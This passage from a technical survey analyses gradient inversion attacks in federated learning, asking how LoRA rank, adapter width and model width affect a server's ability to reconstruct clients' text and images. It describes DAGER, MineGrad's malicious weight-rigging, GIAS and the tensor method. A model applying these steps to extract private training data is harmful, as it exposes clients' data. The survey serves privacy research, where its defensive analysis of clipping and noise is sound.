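| Span test with more than r tokens | True tokens can fail | Wrong tokens can pass |

The gradient of A resembles that of an adapter's down-projection. It has only r rows, each in the span of the inputs, so the same limit of r independent inputs applies.

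### The first training step

LoRA normally starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so that BA is zero and training begins from the unchanged pretrained model. A's first gradient is then zero too. Take r = 1, A = (1, 0, 1) and the input from the earlier example, x = (2, −1, 3), with δ = (0.5, −0.2):

1. At the start, B = (0, 0) and Ax = 5. The client sends G_A = (0, 0, 0) and G_B = (2.5, −1).
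2. With a learning rate of 0.1, B becomes (−0.25, 0.1). A doesn't change.
3. Suppose the client trains on x again and the error signal is now (0.4, −0.1). Then Bᵀδ = −0.11, and the client sends G_A = −0.11x = (−0.22, 0.11, −0.33).

Even if the server could recover Ax = 5 from the first update, this would reveal only that the first and third entries of x add up to 5. The second update gives the direction of x in all three dimensions. The length and sign remain unknown, as in other layers without a bias gradient, because LoRA usually leaves the biases frozen.

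A's gradient has only one row, so it can't record two inputs separately. If the second step also includes the input (1, 1, 0) with the error signal (−0.4, 0.1), A's gradient becomes −0.11 times (1, −2, 3), which isn't a multiple of either input.

Because B starts at zero, one plain gradient step makes it a multiple of its own first gradient. Its rank is then at most the number of inputs in that step, and A's next gradient can't have a higher rank than B. If the first step used 20 tokens, A's second gradient spans at most 20 directions, even with r = 256. A client that takes several local steps before it replies will already expose full inputs in the first round, because B is no longer zero by the second step. The resulting change in A is small, since it scales with the square of the learning rate.

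For text, the projected inputs may be enough to identify the tokens. The server can multiply every vocabulary vector by A and check whether the result lies in the row span of B's gradient. In principle, this works from the first step if the batch has fewer than r independent tokens. Starting B at zero temporarily hides d − r dimensions of every input, which matters for reconstructing a photograph but not necessarily for identifying a word from a known list.

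The same reasoning applies to FFA-LoRA, a variant from *Improving LoRA in Privacy-preserving Federated Learning* (2024) that keeps A at its random starting values and trains only B. It is designed to make training work better when clients add noise for privacy, but it also means the server never receives a gradient for A. The server still knows the projection A. *Improving Parameter-Efficient Federated Learning with Differentially Private Refactorization* (2026) describes a version of the algorithm in which the server itself draws A.

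### What a passive server has recovered

An appendix to *DAGER* applies the span test to A's gradient in each layer instead of the full weight gradient. Because B starts at zero, A's gradient is also zero at first, so the researchers trained the model for three passes through the data before attacking it. With r = 256, the attack scored 94.8 on ROUGE-1 and 94.2 on ROUGE-2 for Rotten Tomatoes reviews. It scored above 99 on full gradients from a model of the same type.

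The paper describes its set-up inconsistently. The main text presents r = 256 as standard for LLaMa-2, but the appendix lists LLaMa-3.1 8B as the model used in the experiment. The appendix also gives a batch size of 4, while the caption of the results table implies 16. A batch of 4 fits the scores better, because four average reviews contain about 84 words, well within a limit of 256, while sixteen contain about 336.

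Most LoRA modules are much narrower than this. *MineGrad* cites the original LoRA paper for typical ranks of 1 to 64. With r = 8, a single CoLA sentence would reach the span test's limit. When Sami and colleagues ran *DAGER* on 16-token texts, its scores fell sharply once r was below 16.

A passive server might exceed this limit somewhat. If the client adapts the query, key and value projections, their three A matrices receive the same token vectors, so the server can pool the rows and get up to 3r mixtures. It could also pool rows from several rounds if the client reuses the same texts, because the frozen embedding table keeps the first block's inputs the same. But B changes slowly, so rows from successive rounds may be too similar to add much.

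### MineGrad: a different token from each row

The attack in *MineGrad* needs a malicious server, which prepares the frozen model once and sets the LoRA matrices in each round. Like PEFTLeak, it makes every block receive the same token vectors, so that the blocks' limits add up. LoRA has no activation function to separate the vectors, so *MineGrad* gives one chosen token a far greater weight than the others in each row of A's gradient. (The paper uses the letters A and B the other way round.) In outline:

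1. The server gives each position a vector with two large entries in places of its own, one of +100 and one of −100. Ordinary word-vector entries lie between −1 and 1.
2. It sets the frozen layers so that each token attends only to itself and the MLPs contribute nothing. Every block except the last then passes the token vectors on almost unchanged.
3. It assigns r different positions to each block, one for each row of A. It fills A with zeros and puts a single 1 in each column of B, at the place of the assigned position's −100.
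4. The last block averages all the token vectors, and the classifier turns the positions' +100 entries into a very high score for one class.
5. When the gradients arrive, the server divides each row of A's gradient by a known factor and subtracts the position vector, which leaves the word vector.

Layer normalisation makes the weighting possible. Changing a row of A would change one entry of each token vector, at the place where the assigned position has its −100. Normalisation divides a vector by the standard deviation of its entries, so this would also rescale the token's +100 entry and change the class score. The effect is proportional to the product of the two entries. This product has a magnitude of about 10,000 for the assigned token, but at most about 100 for any other token, because the entry that A changes there is an ordinary one.

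Starting with zeros in A and non-zero numbers in B reverses the usual arrangement. BA is still zero, so the modules don't change the token vectors, but A's gradient now contains full inputs from the first step. If the text belongs to the class that the server favours, the loss and gradient are already close to zero. This reveals the label, and the server can favour a different class in the next round.

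The main tests used texts of 16 tokens, r = 4 and four blocks. Across 100 texts from each of five datasets, including news articles and Yelp reviews, ROUGE-L was 100 for BERT base and both sizes of RoBERTa, and between 91 and 94 for BERT large. On GPT-2, the attack recovered more than 99% of the tokens. For 32-token texts from Yahoo Answers, the share of tokens recovered from RoBERTa base fell to 79%. Replacing the model's word vectors with more widely spread ones improved results on longer texts, though.

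For a batch of texts, each row of the gradient gives the average of the word vectors at one position. The server replaces the vocabulary's vectors with random ones, then looks for the words whose vectors are most similar to that average. This recovered at least 97.8% of the tokens for batches of eight, but only 42% to 52% for batches of 64. The method finds the words at each position but not which text each word came from.

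The attack works on single images without a vocabulary, because the server can convert the recovered patch vectors back to pixels. On a vision transformer with r = 4, the average LPIPS over 100 images was 0.20 for CIFAR-10 and 0.21 for CIFAR-100. The recovered images were recognisable but less exact than the patches PEFTLeak recovered from adapters.

*MineGrad* doesn't need public data resembling the client's, but the client must use the server's weights without checking them. The prepared model is useless as a classifier. By a rough calculation from the published settings, its loss on a text from any class but the favoured one would be in the thousands, compared with about 2.3 for random guessing among ten classes. Sami and colleagues argue that a client may not notice because training usually runs in the background, and the server needs only one round. They also found that the attack failed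 when the client clipped its gradients (limited their size).

### LoRA-tuned vision transformers

Images have no vocabulary, so a passive server can't test candidates one by one, and attacks rely on gradient matching instead. *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (2025) noted that few had studied this for LoRA. It proposed adjusting the weights of an image generator until its output produces LoRA gradients similar to the client's, with penalties for rough images and misaligned patches.

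Badiya, Manna and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Privacy Promise*, first measured how much LoRA weakens the signal. They computed one gradient per picture for ViT-Small, a small vision transformer. Training the whole model gives about 21 million numbers per gradient, and LoRA with r = 128 gives about 3.5 million. They compressed each gradient to 8,192 numbers with a random projection that roughly preserves distances, then estimated the effective dimension in two ways:

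- Some estimates used the distances from each gradient to its nearest neighbours. In a set with few dimensions, these distances grow quickly from one neighbour to the next.
- Others measured how the gradient responds to small changes in the picture, and counted the independent directions of change that account for most of the response.

The effective dimension was lower with LoRA than with full training. This supports the idea that fewer trainable parameters make inversion harder, but it doesn't show at what point a picture becomes unrecoverable.

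Frozen position embeddings also hinder the attacker. An image with its patches in the wrong places can produce nearly the same LoRA gradients as the real image, so gradient matching often returned jumbled images.

Badiya and colleagues address both problems by building on GIAS, an earlier attack that searches among the outputs of a generator trained on similar public pictures. Limiting the search to these outputs excludes images that don't look real, which makes up for some of the missing information. They also add trainable position embeddings to every block of the client's model. As Lu and colleagues showed for full training, the gradient of a position embedding contains a separate error vector for each patch of a single picture. The value of r doesn't limit these gradients, so the server regains much of the information lost through LoRA.

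The table gives the average PSNR in decibels. Badiya and colleagues used r = 128 except where they varied it, and they assumed that the attacker knew the labels.

| Client's data | GIAS | GIAS with trainable position embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| One CIFAR-10 picture, B starts at zero | 13.5 | 23.5 |
| One CIFAR-10 picture, A and B both start random | 15.8 | 25.9 |
| Four CIFAR-10 pictures, one step | 12.1 | 21.0 |
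| One CelebA face, 128 by 128 pixels | 11.7 | 19.5 |
| One photograph from Stanford Cars, 64 by 64 pixels | 9.0 | 20.8 |
| Sixteen CIFAR-10 pictures, two to eight local steps | 10.8–11.0 | 13.1–13.6 |

The paper's main CIFAR-10 scores match those for starting both LoRA matrices, A and B, at random values, whereas LoRA normally starts B at zero. The usual start lowered both attacks' scores by about 2.3 to 2.4 decibels, as expected when A's gradient is zero, but did not prevent recognisable reconstructions.

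Lowering r didn't prevent the attacks either. At r = 16, the position embeddings still improved the PSNR of GIAS by 10.7 decibels, even though a CIFAR-10 image has 64 patches of 4 by 4 pixels, four times r. Larger batches protected the images better. With 32 images per batch, the improved attack reached an average PSNR of only 11.8 decibels.

Badiya and colleagues call their server honest but curious because it only analyses the updates it receives. But the server also prescribes the architecture, which the stricter definition of Geiping and colleagues doesn't allow. Clients would have little reason to object to the extra embeddings, because they didn't reduce accuracy. The model scored 97.8% with them and 97.7% without them on CIFAR-10, and 85.0% and 84.4% on Stanford Cars. Without the extra embeddings, none of the three attacks tested on single CIFAR-10 pictures averaged more than 15.8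 decibels.

### How much protection a small r gives

The limit of r tokens applies to the span test, which uses far less information than the gradients contain. With r = 8 on the query and value projections of all 12 blocks of GPT-2, a client sends 294,912 numbers. Identifying 391 tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary takes about 6,100 bits, which a few hundred of those numbers could hold. A small r alone is therefore no reason to assume that the text can't be recovered, though this count doesn't prove that recovery is possible.

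Other methods already recover some information beyond the limit. *FedSpy-LLM* (2026) combines the linear relation between token vectors and gradients with a separate step for word order, and reports better recovery than earlier attacks under several parameter-efficient methods. ReCIT, which targets personal details such as those in emails, combines token extraction with what the model has memorised. *Mitigating Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) tested ReCIT on LoRA and three other fine-tuning methods, and found that the attack extracted fewer personal details as the batch size grew from 2 to 128.

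A smaller r may help more against people who see only the finished model. *LoRA Provides Differential Privacy by Design via Random Sketching* (2024) describes LoRA as adding random noise to the gradient, with more noise for smaller r. It found that LoRA made membership inference harder, where an attacker tries to work out whether a particular example was in the training data. When B starts at zero, the first step changes the layer's weights by a multiple of GAᵀA, so the randomness comes from A. This randomness doesn't protect against a federated server, which knows A and receives B's gradient directly.

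Against a passive server with an ordinary model, a small r is useful when each update covers many more than r tokens, because it defeats the only test shown to recover near-exact text from LoRA gradients. It does little to protect a client who trains on one short message, and it doesn't guarantee protection against better attacks. A server that can choose the architecture can request other gradients that r doesn't limit. A malicious server that controls the frozen weights can make up for a small r just by using more blocks. *MineGrad* did this with r = 2 and reached the same scores as with r = 16 in a single block.

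## Theory: how recovery depends on the number of neurons

The claim that wider layers leak more can mean that an attacker can recover more inputs from one gradient, or that the attacker can recover the same inputs more accurately. Counting equations supports the first meaning, while the second rests on a statistical argument that covers a much narrower class of networks.

### Counting equations and unknowns

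The simplest case is a two-layer network with a single output:

f(x) = a₁φ(w₁·x) + … + a_mφ(w_m·x)

Here φ is the activation function. Each hidden neuron has d input weights and one output weight, so the gradient contains m(d + 1) numbers. Each training example has d + 1 unknowns, namely the d entries of the input and the label. With fewer equations than unknowns, a system normally has many solutions, so the attacker needs

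m(d + 1) ≥ n(d + 1), which means m ≥ n

Wang, Lee and Lei (2023), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Model Gradient, Provably*, state more generally that the gradient must have at least as many entries as the batch has unknowns. A batch of 32 photographs needs 32 neurons at any resolution, because each extra pixel adds one unknown per photograph and one equation per neuron.

Qian and colleagues arrive at the same condition for a classifier with c classes and biases in both layers. Their full inequality is

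c + mc + m + md ≥ nc + nm + nd

The left side counts the gradient entries for the output biases, output weights, hidden biases and hidden weights. The right side counts unknowns, and its middle term apparently stands for the values of the hidden neurons. Solving for m gives

m ≥ (n(c + d) − c) / (c + d + 1 − n)

This is close to n only if n is much smaller than d, as Qian and colleagues assume. With d = 768 and two classes, 32 inputs would need 34 neurons, 391 would need 793, and 700 would need 7,592. But the server knows the first layer's weights, so the inputs already determine the hidden values. Without that middle term, the requirement returns to m ≥ n for all three batch sizes.

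One of their own tests fits the looser count. They reconstructed four handwritten digits from a network with four hidden neurons, although that system is two equations short under the full inequality. Penalising similarity between the reconstructed images greatly improved the result. They also showed reconstructions for batches of 16 and 100, but found high-dimensional inputs very difficult to separate in practice.

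Having enough equations doesn't guarantee that the inputs can be recovered, because some equations can be redundant. Wang and colleagues give two examples. If φ is linear, the gradient depends on the inputs only through the weighted sum r₁x₁ + … + rₙxₙ, where r_i is the prediction for input i minus its label, so adding neurons reveals nothing beyond that sum. If φ is quadratic, the gradient depends only on r₁x₁x₁ᵀ + … + rₙxₙxₙᵀ, which reveals at most the span of the inputs.

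Having too few equations doesn't always protect the client either, because the count treats every entry of an input as a free number, while a GPT-2 token takes only about 16 bits to specify. For continuous inputs, however, the altered batches of Pan and colleagues, described earlier, prove that some batches can't be recovered from a narrow first layer, no matter how deep the network is.

### Limits for each matrix in a transformer

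An attack that uses only the span of one weight gradient has a stricter limit than the equation count. As shown earlier, the rank can't exceed the number of neurons or the length of the layer input, so the limit is the smaller of the two. The table gives it for GPT-2, with r = 64 for the adapters and r = 8 for LoRA as examples:

| Trainable matrix | Neurons | Length of layer input | Limit in GPT-2 base | Limit in GPT-2 large |
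|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query, key or value projection | d | d | 768 | 1,280 |
| MLP up-projection | 4d | d | 768 | 1,280 |
| MLP down-projection | d | 4d | 768 | 1,280 |
| Adapter down-projection | r | d | 64 | 64 |
| Adapter up-projection | d | r | 64 | 64 |
| LoRA matrix A | r | d | 8 | 8 |
| LoRA matrix B | d | r | 8 | 8 |

In this table, d is the length of the token vector. The limits are on the number of independent vectors, and a practical attack must stay somewhat below them.

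The limit rises with the length of the token vector or, for adapters and LoRA, with r. Making only the MLP wider doesn't raise its limit. If GPT-2 base had 6,144 neurons in each up-projection instead of 3,072, the span test would still stop working at 768 tokens.

### Each neuron as a sample of one function

The claim about accuracy comes from a different attack. Wang and colleagues analyse the two-layer network above with a squared loss. The server sets every output weight to 1/m and draws all the input weights from a standard normal distribution. The network doesn't have to learn or memorise anything first. Apart from a constant factor, the derivative of the loss with respect to output weight a_j is

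g_j = r₁φ(w_j·x₁) + … + rₙφ(w_j·xₙ)

The prediction averages over many random neurons, so in a wide network the differences r₁ to rₙ barely depend on which weights the server happened to draw. They are nearly constants, and g_j is then the value at w_j of a single function:

g(w) = r₁φ(w·x₁) + … + rₙφ(w·xₙ)

The client's data determine the function g, which is the same for every neuron. Each neuron thus gives the server one slightly noisy sample of g at a random point that the server knows, so the server gets as many samples as there are neurons.

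To get from these samples to the inputs, the attack uses Stein's lemma, which relates averages of a function to averages of its derivatives. For a standard normal number Z, the simplest version is

average of g(Z)·Z = average of g′(Z)

If g(z) = z³, for instance, both sides equal 3. The versions for higher derivatives replace Z with a polynomial in Z. Differentiating φ(w·x) with respect to w produces a factor of x each time, so higher derivatives contain products of more copies of each input:

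| Derivative | Average that the server can estimate | Information about the inputs |
|---|---|---|
| First | c₁x₁ + … + cₙxₙ | One weighted sum |
| Second | c₁x₁x₁ᵀ + … + cₙxₙxₙᵀ | Their span |
| Third | c₁x₁⊗x₁⊗x₁ + … + cₙxₙ⊗xₙ⊗xₙ | The individual inputs |

The coefficients differ from row to row. The expression in the last row is a third-order tensor, which is a d by d by d array. Each entry of the array is a sum of products, and each product multiplies three entries of the same input.

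A small example shows why the third derivative is necessary. With all coefficients equal to 1, the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) give the same second-order matrix as (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), so the server couldn't tell the two pairs apart from it. Their third-order tensors differ, with a first entry of 1 for the first pair and 0.71 for the second. If the inputs are linearly independent, only one set of n terms produces the tensor. This removes the earlier ambiguity, where infinitely many sets of inputs fit the same weight gradient.

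The attack has four steps:

1. Estimate the second-order matrix and use it to find the span of the inputs.
2. Estimate the third-order tensor within that span. For five inputs of 768 numbers, this reduces the tensor from 453 million entries to 125.
3. Decompose the tensor into n terms and convert each one back to a vector of d numbers.
4. Work out the signs of the vectors and the labels.

The third derivative of φ must not average to zero. ReLU's does, by symmetry, so Wang and colleagues use the fourth derivative instead and reduce the result to third order by multiplying it by a fixed vector. They allow any unit vector, but one perpendicular to an input would erase that input from the result.

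### How the error falls with width

An average over m random samples has an error proportional to 1/√m in each of d directions. The main theorem therefore bounds the average reconstruction error for inputs of length one by a term of order √(d/m), once m exceeds some multiple of d. The theorem's notation hides factors that depend on the batch size. Liu and colleagues make one of them explicit and give an upper bound of about n√(d/m).

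Liu and colleagues also derive a lower bound on the error of any attack when every gradient entry has normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. They use the Cramér–Rao inequality, which limits how precisely anyone can estimate a quantity from noisy measurements. An input is easier to estimate if small changes in it cause large changes in the gradient. They show that this sensitivity, squared and summed over all gradient entries and input coordinates, is at most of order md, so the error is at least about σ√(d/m).

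Both bounds depend on width in the same way, so quadrupling the number of neurons halves them. The table shows √(d/m) for d = 768. The last column converts it to the cosine similarity between a true input and a reconstruction at that distance, if both have length one:

| Neurons m | √(d/m) | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3,072 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 12,288 | 0.25 | 0.97 |
| 76,800 | 0.10 | 0.995 |

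If all hidden constants are set to 1, the upper bound on the reconstruction error for a single input is 0.5 with the 3,072 neurons of GPT-2's up-projection. A reconstruction with that error would be recognisably related to the input but far from exact. Reducing the bound to 0.1 would take 76,800 neurons, 25 times as many. For four inputs, the bound with 3,072 neurons is 2, the greatest possible distance between two vectors of length one, and reducing it to 0.1 would take about 1.2 million neurons.

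As noted earlier, d usually grows along with m in real transformers:

| Model | Token vector d | MLP neurons m | Limit of the span test | √(d/m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 base | 768 | 3,072 | 768 | 0.50 |
| GPT-2 large | 1,280 | 5,120 | 1,280 | 0.50 |
| LLaMa-2, 7 billion parameters | 4,096 | 11,008 | 4,096 | 0.61 |

The two claims about width lead to different predictions for a larger model of this kind. The span test can handle more tokens, but the accuracy bound stays the same or gets slightly worse.

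### How far the assumptions hold

The upper bound applies to the tensor attack, not to the information in the gradient. The SPEAR attack recovered batches of 20 ImageNet photographs almost exactly from a network with 200 neurons per layer. Each photograph contained about 1.6 million numbers, so √(d/m) is 88 and the bound is useless, yet the gradient still determined the photographs. Without noise, an attack that uses the algebraic structure of the gradient can be exact at widths where the tensor attack would fail completely.

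The lower bound is zero when σ is zero, so it gives no protection to a client who sends exact gradients. Liu and colleagues also use a form of the Cramér–Rao inequality that applies only to unbiased estimates, which are correct on average, and an attacker may do better with a biased one. For example, always guessing the zero vector gives an error of exactly 1 for inputs of length one, even when σ√(d/m) is 10. Knowing the vocabulary helps much more, because an attacker whose estimate is close to a token's vector can replace the estimate with the exact vector.

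The theorem also requires small batches of clearly different inputs. The batch can't be much larger than the fourth root of d, which is about 5 for d = 768. A batch of 32 would need a d of about a million, and the 391 tokens in the *DAGER* experiment would need a d of 23 billion. Wang and colleagues need this condition for a fast algorithm, but they argue that linear independence is enough to identify the inputs if computing power is unlimited.

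Similar inputs increase the error. For two inputs of length one with cosine similarity ρ, the bound contains the factor 1/(1 − ρ). At ρ = 0.9, the error bound is ten times as large as for perpendicular inputs, and compensating for this takes 100 times as many neurons. The factor is infinite when inputs are repeated. In experiments on image features, Liu and colleagues found that individual reconstructions were much worse when the images belonged to the same class, though they could still recover the span.

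A pretrained transformer's weights also aren't independent normal numbers, and it has many more than two layers. Wang and colleagues extend their attack to deeper networks, mainly by letting the server set the early layers to pass the input on unchanged. With ReLU, this takes at least 2d neurons per layer, half for the positive parts of the input and half for the negative parts. They also discuss deep networks with random weights, where an attacker can sometimes undo the early layers. In their analysis, extra depth adds equations but neither helps nor hurts the attacker. They leave open whether this is true of the networks themselves or only a result of their method.

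The main numerical test used two perpendicular inputs and varied d while keeping the width fixed at 5,000 neurons. The errors were small with tanh and sigmoid activations. This confirms that the method works in the setting of the theorem, but separating two perpendicular inputs is much easier than separating a batch of real data.

Liu and colleagues took the theory closer to practice by adding a layer of 16,384 neurons to ResNet-18, a convolutional image classifier with 512 features. They kept trained weights for 4,096 of the neurons and gave the rest random weights. √(d/m) is 0.18, and the measured error without a defence was 0.171 for one picture and 0.175 for eight. The close match is probably a coincidence, because the constants are unknown. The error also barely grew with batch size, although an upper bound proportional to batch size would have allowed an eightfold increase. But this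 error measures how well the attack recovered the span of the features, which is easier than recovering each one.

### BERT's pooler

BERT contains a small two-layer network of the kind the theory describes. Its pooler, a linear layer followed by a tanh activation, takes one final vector per sentence and passes its output to a classifier. In *Beyond Gradient and Priors in Privacy Attacks*, Li, Liu and Lei (2023) used the tensor method to estimate the direction of the pooler's input. They then added a term to LAMP, the gradient matching attack for text, that rewards candidate sentences whose final vectors point in the recovered direction.

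The pooler in BERT base has 768 neurons and 768 inputs, so √(d/m) is 1. Li and colleagues found this layer too narrow for the tensor method, so they enlarged it to about 30,000 neurons, the size of BERT's vocabulary. The first 768 neurons kept their pretrained weights, and the rest got random ones. They also set most of the new input weights to zero, so that the attack had to recover only 100 of the 768 dimensions. Together, these changes improve the ratio from 1 to about 0.06.

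For a single sentence, the recovered direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 with the true one, however many dimensions they tried to recover. The similarity was lower for larger batches. The table shows the average gain in ROUGE-1 over LAMP for batches of one, two, four and eight sentences:

| Activation after the pooler | CoLA | SST-2 | Rotten Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanh, as in BERT | 0.3 | 3.1 | 1.7 |
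| ReLU | 0.7 | 3.4 | 2.8 |
| SELU | 7.1 | 7.3 | 7.6 |
| x³ + x² | 1.2 | 11.4 | 5.8 |

With BERT's own activation, the gains were small. Li and colleagues suspect that derivatives averaging to zero weaken the estimates for tanh and ReLU. This agrees with the theory, in which the problem arises at the second derivative for tanh and the third for ReLU. The polynomial and SELU, a relative of ReLU that curves below zero, lack the symmetry that makes these derivatives average to zero. The gains for SELU were largest with two sentences, at about 10 to 12 points, and fell to between 4 and 6 points with eight sentences.

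Even these results were obtained under conditions that favour the attacker. The tensor method returns the sentence vectors in no particular order, and Li and colleagues ordered them by comparing them with the true vectors, which a real attacker doesn't have. Eight sentences have 40,320 possible orders. The attacker is also assumed to know the labels and sentence lengths. A server that enlarges a layer, changes its activation and resets most of its weights is not passive in the sense used here, even though training can continue normally afterwards.

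Width alone doesn't justify Li and colleagues' expectation that the enlargement will become unnecessary in models as wide as GPT-3. If a wider model's pooler still has as many neurons as inputs, √(d/m) stays at 1. The ratio falls only if the server still limits the attack to a fixed number of dimensions, as in this experiment.

Both attacks had weak results on RoBERTa, whose classifier has a similar pair of layers. ROUGE-1 rose from 15.5 to 17.4 on CoLA and fell from 20.1 to 19.7 on SST-2.

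### When extra width need not reduce privacy

The lower bound of Liu and colleagues falls with width because the gradient grows while the noise stays the same size. In their network, the derivative for each output weight has about the same size at any width, so the length of the whole gradient grows roughly as √m.

This changes if the client clips the gradient, shrinking it to a maximum length C before adding noise. The lower bound is then multiplied by the gradient's original length divided by C. Since that length grows as √m, the width cancels:

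σ√(d/m) · √m / C = σ√d / C

Going from 3,072 to 12,288 neurons doubles the length of the gradient. Clipping then halves it, so the same noise is twice as strong relative to the signal. This offsets the attacker's gain from having four times as many samples.

Differential privacy leads to a similar conclusion. It is a formal guarantee that limits how much any one example can affect the distribution of what the server sees. Liu and colleagues calculate that, without clipping, noise whose variance grows in proportion to m is enough for a given guarantee. If the client clips each example's gradient to length C, the most one example can change the sum depends on C, so the required noise doesn't depend on m. The guarantee holds against every attack, not only the tensor method.

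Two networks of the same width can get different protection from the same amount of noise, because the scale of the initial weights also matters. Liu and colleagues draw output weights of order 1/m. If the output weights are instead of order 1 and the network divides its output by √m, each neuron's contribution to the gradient shrinks as the network gets wider, and the gradient's total length stays roughly constant. Repeating their calculation for this network gives a lower bound of about σ√d, which doesn't depend on m even without clipping.

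All these arguments require noise. Clipping alone multiplies the whole gradient by one number, which leaves its span unchanged.

### Reconstructing data from finished weights

Other theoretical work examines how wide a model must be before an attacker can recover its training data from the trained weights alone, without seeing any gradients. In *A Law of Data Reconstruction for Random Features (and Beyond)*, Iurada, Bombari and colleagues (2026) study a two-layer network whose first layer keeps its random weights, so training changes only one output weight per neuron. They find that the whole training set becomes recoverable once the number of trained parameters is well above dn, where d is the input dimension and n is the number of training examples.

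In one experiment, such models were trained on 100 CIFAR-10 pictures of frogs and trucks, each with 3,072 values. A model with more than 100 neurons could fit all the labels, but the reconstruction error fell only when the number of neurons was on the order of 307,200, the total number of values in the pictures. With ten times that many neurons, the reconstructions looked very similar to the originals.

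The attack again relies on a span, because after training from zero, the vector of output weights is a linear combination of the training pictures' hidden activations. The attacker searches for pictures whose activations can be combined into the same vector. Iurada and colleagues prove that if the activations of n candidate inputs span those of all the training inputs, every candidate must be close to a real training input. They rule out duplicates among the candidates only for n = 2. The method also worked on ordinary two-layer networks and on deep residual networks.

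Both this threshold and the gradient condition m ≥ n compare how many numbers an attacker sees with how many must be recovered, but they lead to very different widths. For the same 100 pictures, the gradient condition requires 100 neurons, because each neuron contributes 3,073 gradient entries, while recovery from the finished model requires over 300,000 neurons, because each contributes one trained weight. For finished weights, n is also the size of the whole training set, while for a gradient it is only the size of the batch used in one update, which is usually far smaller.

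## Experiments: how recovery changes with width

In theory, the span test can handle more tokens when the token vectors have more dimensions or, for an adapter, when its inner width is larger. Several experiments compare models of different widths, but most of these models also differ in depth, vocabulary or other respects. The tests that change only one width mostly use adapters and small image networks.

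### From GPT-2 to LLaMa-2

*DAGER* includes results for three decoders, with token vectors of 768, 1,280 and 4,096 numbers. The table gives ROUGE-1 for the same attack at each batch size:

| Dataset | Model | d | 16 texts | 32 texts | 64 texts | 128 texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | GPT-2 base | 768 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 30.3 |
| | LLaMa-2 7B | 4,096 | 100 | 100 | 99.9 | 99.5 |
| SST-2 | GPT-2 base | 768 | 100 | 100 | 92.9 | 13.7 |
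| | LLaMa-2 7B | 4,096 | 100 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 98.2 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | GPT-2 base | 768 | 100 | 98.0 | 2.8 | 0 |
| | GPT-2 Large | 1,280 | 100 | 100 | 44.1 | 0 |
| | LLaMa-2 7B | 4,096 | 100 | 100 | 97.9 | 99.7 |

GPT-2 base fails on 64 Rotten Tomatoes reviews but recovers 64 CoLA sentences perfectly, so the number of texts can't be what limits the attack. The total number of tokens is a better candidate. Chen and colleagues give average lengths of 7.7 words for CoLA and 21 for Rotten Tomatoes. Counting one token per word gives a rough estimate for each batch, which is too low where the tokeniser splits words and too high where texts begin with the same words. These are the tests closest to the limit, in order of estimated words per dimension:

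| Model and batch | Estimated words | Words divided by d | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, 32 reviews | 672 | 0.52 | 100 |
| GPT-2 base, 64 CoLA sentences | 493 | 0.64 | 100 |
| LLaMa-2 7B, 128 reviews | 2,687 | 0.66 | 99.7 |
| GPT-2 base, 32 reviews | 672 | 0.87 | 98.0 |
| GPT-2 Large, 64 reviews | 1,343 | 1.05 | 44.1 |
| GPT-2 base, 128 CoLA sentences | 986 | 1.28 | 30.3 |
| GPT-2 base, 64 reviews | 1,343 | 1.75 | 2.8 |
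| GPT-2 Large, 128 reviews | 2,687 | 2.10 | 0 |

Recovery is nearly complete up to a ratio of about 0.9 and collapses above 1, even though d differs more than fivefold between the models. The table leaves out SST-2 because *DAGER* describes its texts as 4 to 13 words long, while Chen and colleagues report an average of 19.

The gradients support this estimate. In the test without the rank cutoff, *DAGER* scored a batch as zero if its gradient had full rank in either of the first two blocks. For CoLA, the average score was 100 with 64 sentences and 0 with 128, so every batch of 128 had reached full rank and no batch of 64 had. For Rotten Tomatoes, the average was 93.9 with 32 reviews and 0 with 64. For SST-2, it was 75 with 64 texts, which suggests that about a quarter of those batches had reached full rank.

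The score of 44.1 for GPT-2 Large probably averages near-complete recoveries and failures, because some batches of 64 reviews are under the limit and others are over it. Its ROUGE-2 is 38.1, almost as high as its ROUGE-1. For GPT-2 base on 128 CoLA sentences, where every batch was over the limit, ROUGE-2 was only 14.6, about half of ROUGE-1. Those batches yielded scattered words more often than whole sentences.

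GPT-2 Large has only 67% more dimensions than GPT-2 base, while the batch size doubles at each step of the experiment. The larger model's advantage therefore appears at 64 reviews and is gone at 128, when both models are far over their limits.

A wider model also takes longer to attack. For 100 batches of 32 reviews, the attack took 10.2 hours on GPT-2 base and 39.5 hours on LLaMa-2, even though LLaMa-2 ran on a more powerful graphics card. For 100 batches of 128 reviews, the attack took 523 hours on LLaMa-2, or more than five hours per batch. It took only 1.9 hours in total on GPT-2 base, because it usually found no tokens and stopped early.

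### What else differs between these models

GPT-2 Large has 36 blocks and GPT-2 base has 12, but both use the same vocabulary and position encoding. LLaMa-2 has 32 blocks, rotary position embeddings and a smaller vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Any of these differences could affect recovery.

Depth is an unlikely explanation. The attack uses the gradients of the first two blocks, and later blocks affect those gradients only through the error signals. LLaMa-2 also has fewer blocks than GPT-2 Large, yet it leaks far more text.

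A tokeniser with a smaller vocabulary could make recovery easier or harder. It gives the attacker fewer wrong candidates to reject, but it tends to split text into more tokens, which use up the available dimensions sooner. The attack also scored above 99 on batches of 32 with LLaMa-3.1 8B, which has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens and the same d as LLaMa-2. So a large vocabulary doesn't prevent recovery, at least when the batch is well below the limit.

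Rotary embeddings make recovery slightly easier for LLaMa-2 in the first block, where repeated tokens count only once towards the rank. But the second-block test still needs a layer wide enough to count nearly every token in the batch separately.

Two further tests kept d at 768 and changed the training. After two passes of fine-tuning, GPT-2 base scored 96.4 on 32 reviews and 0.8 on 64. With next-token prediction instead of classification, the scores were 99.6 and 2.3. Both changes alter the error signals, but recovery still failed between 32 and 64 reviews.

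The length of the token vector, d, is therefore the most likely cause of the differences between the models, though no two of them differ only in that length. The comparison also can't separate the effect of d from that of the number of neurons, m, because the query projection has as many neurons as inputs in all three models.

### Counting tokens against adapter neurons

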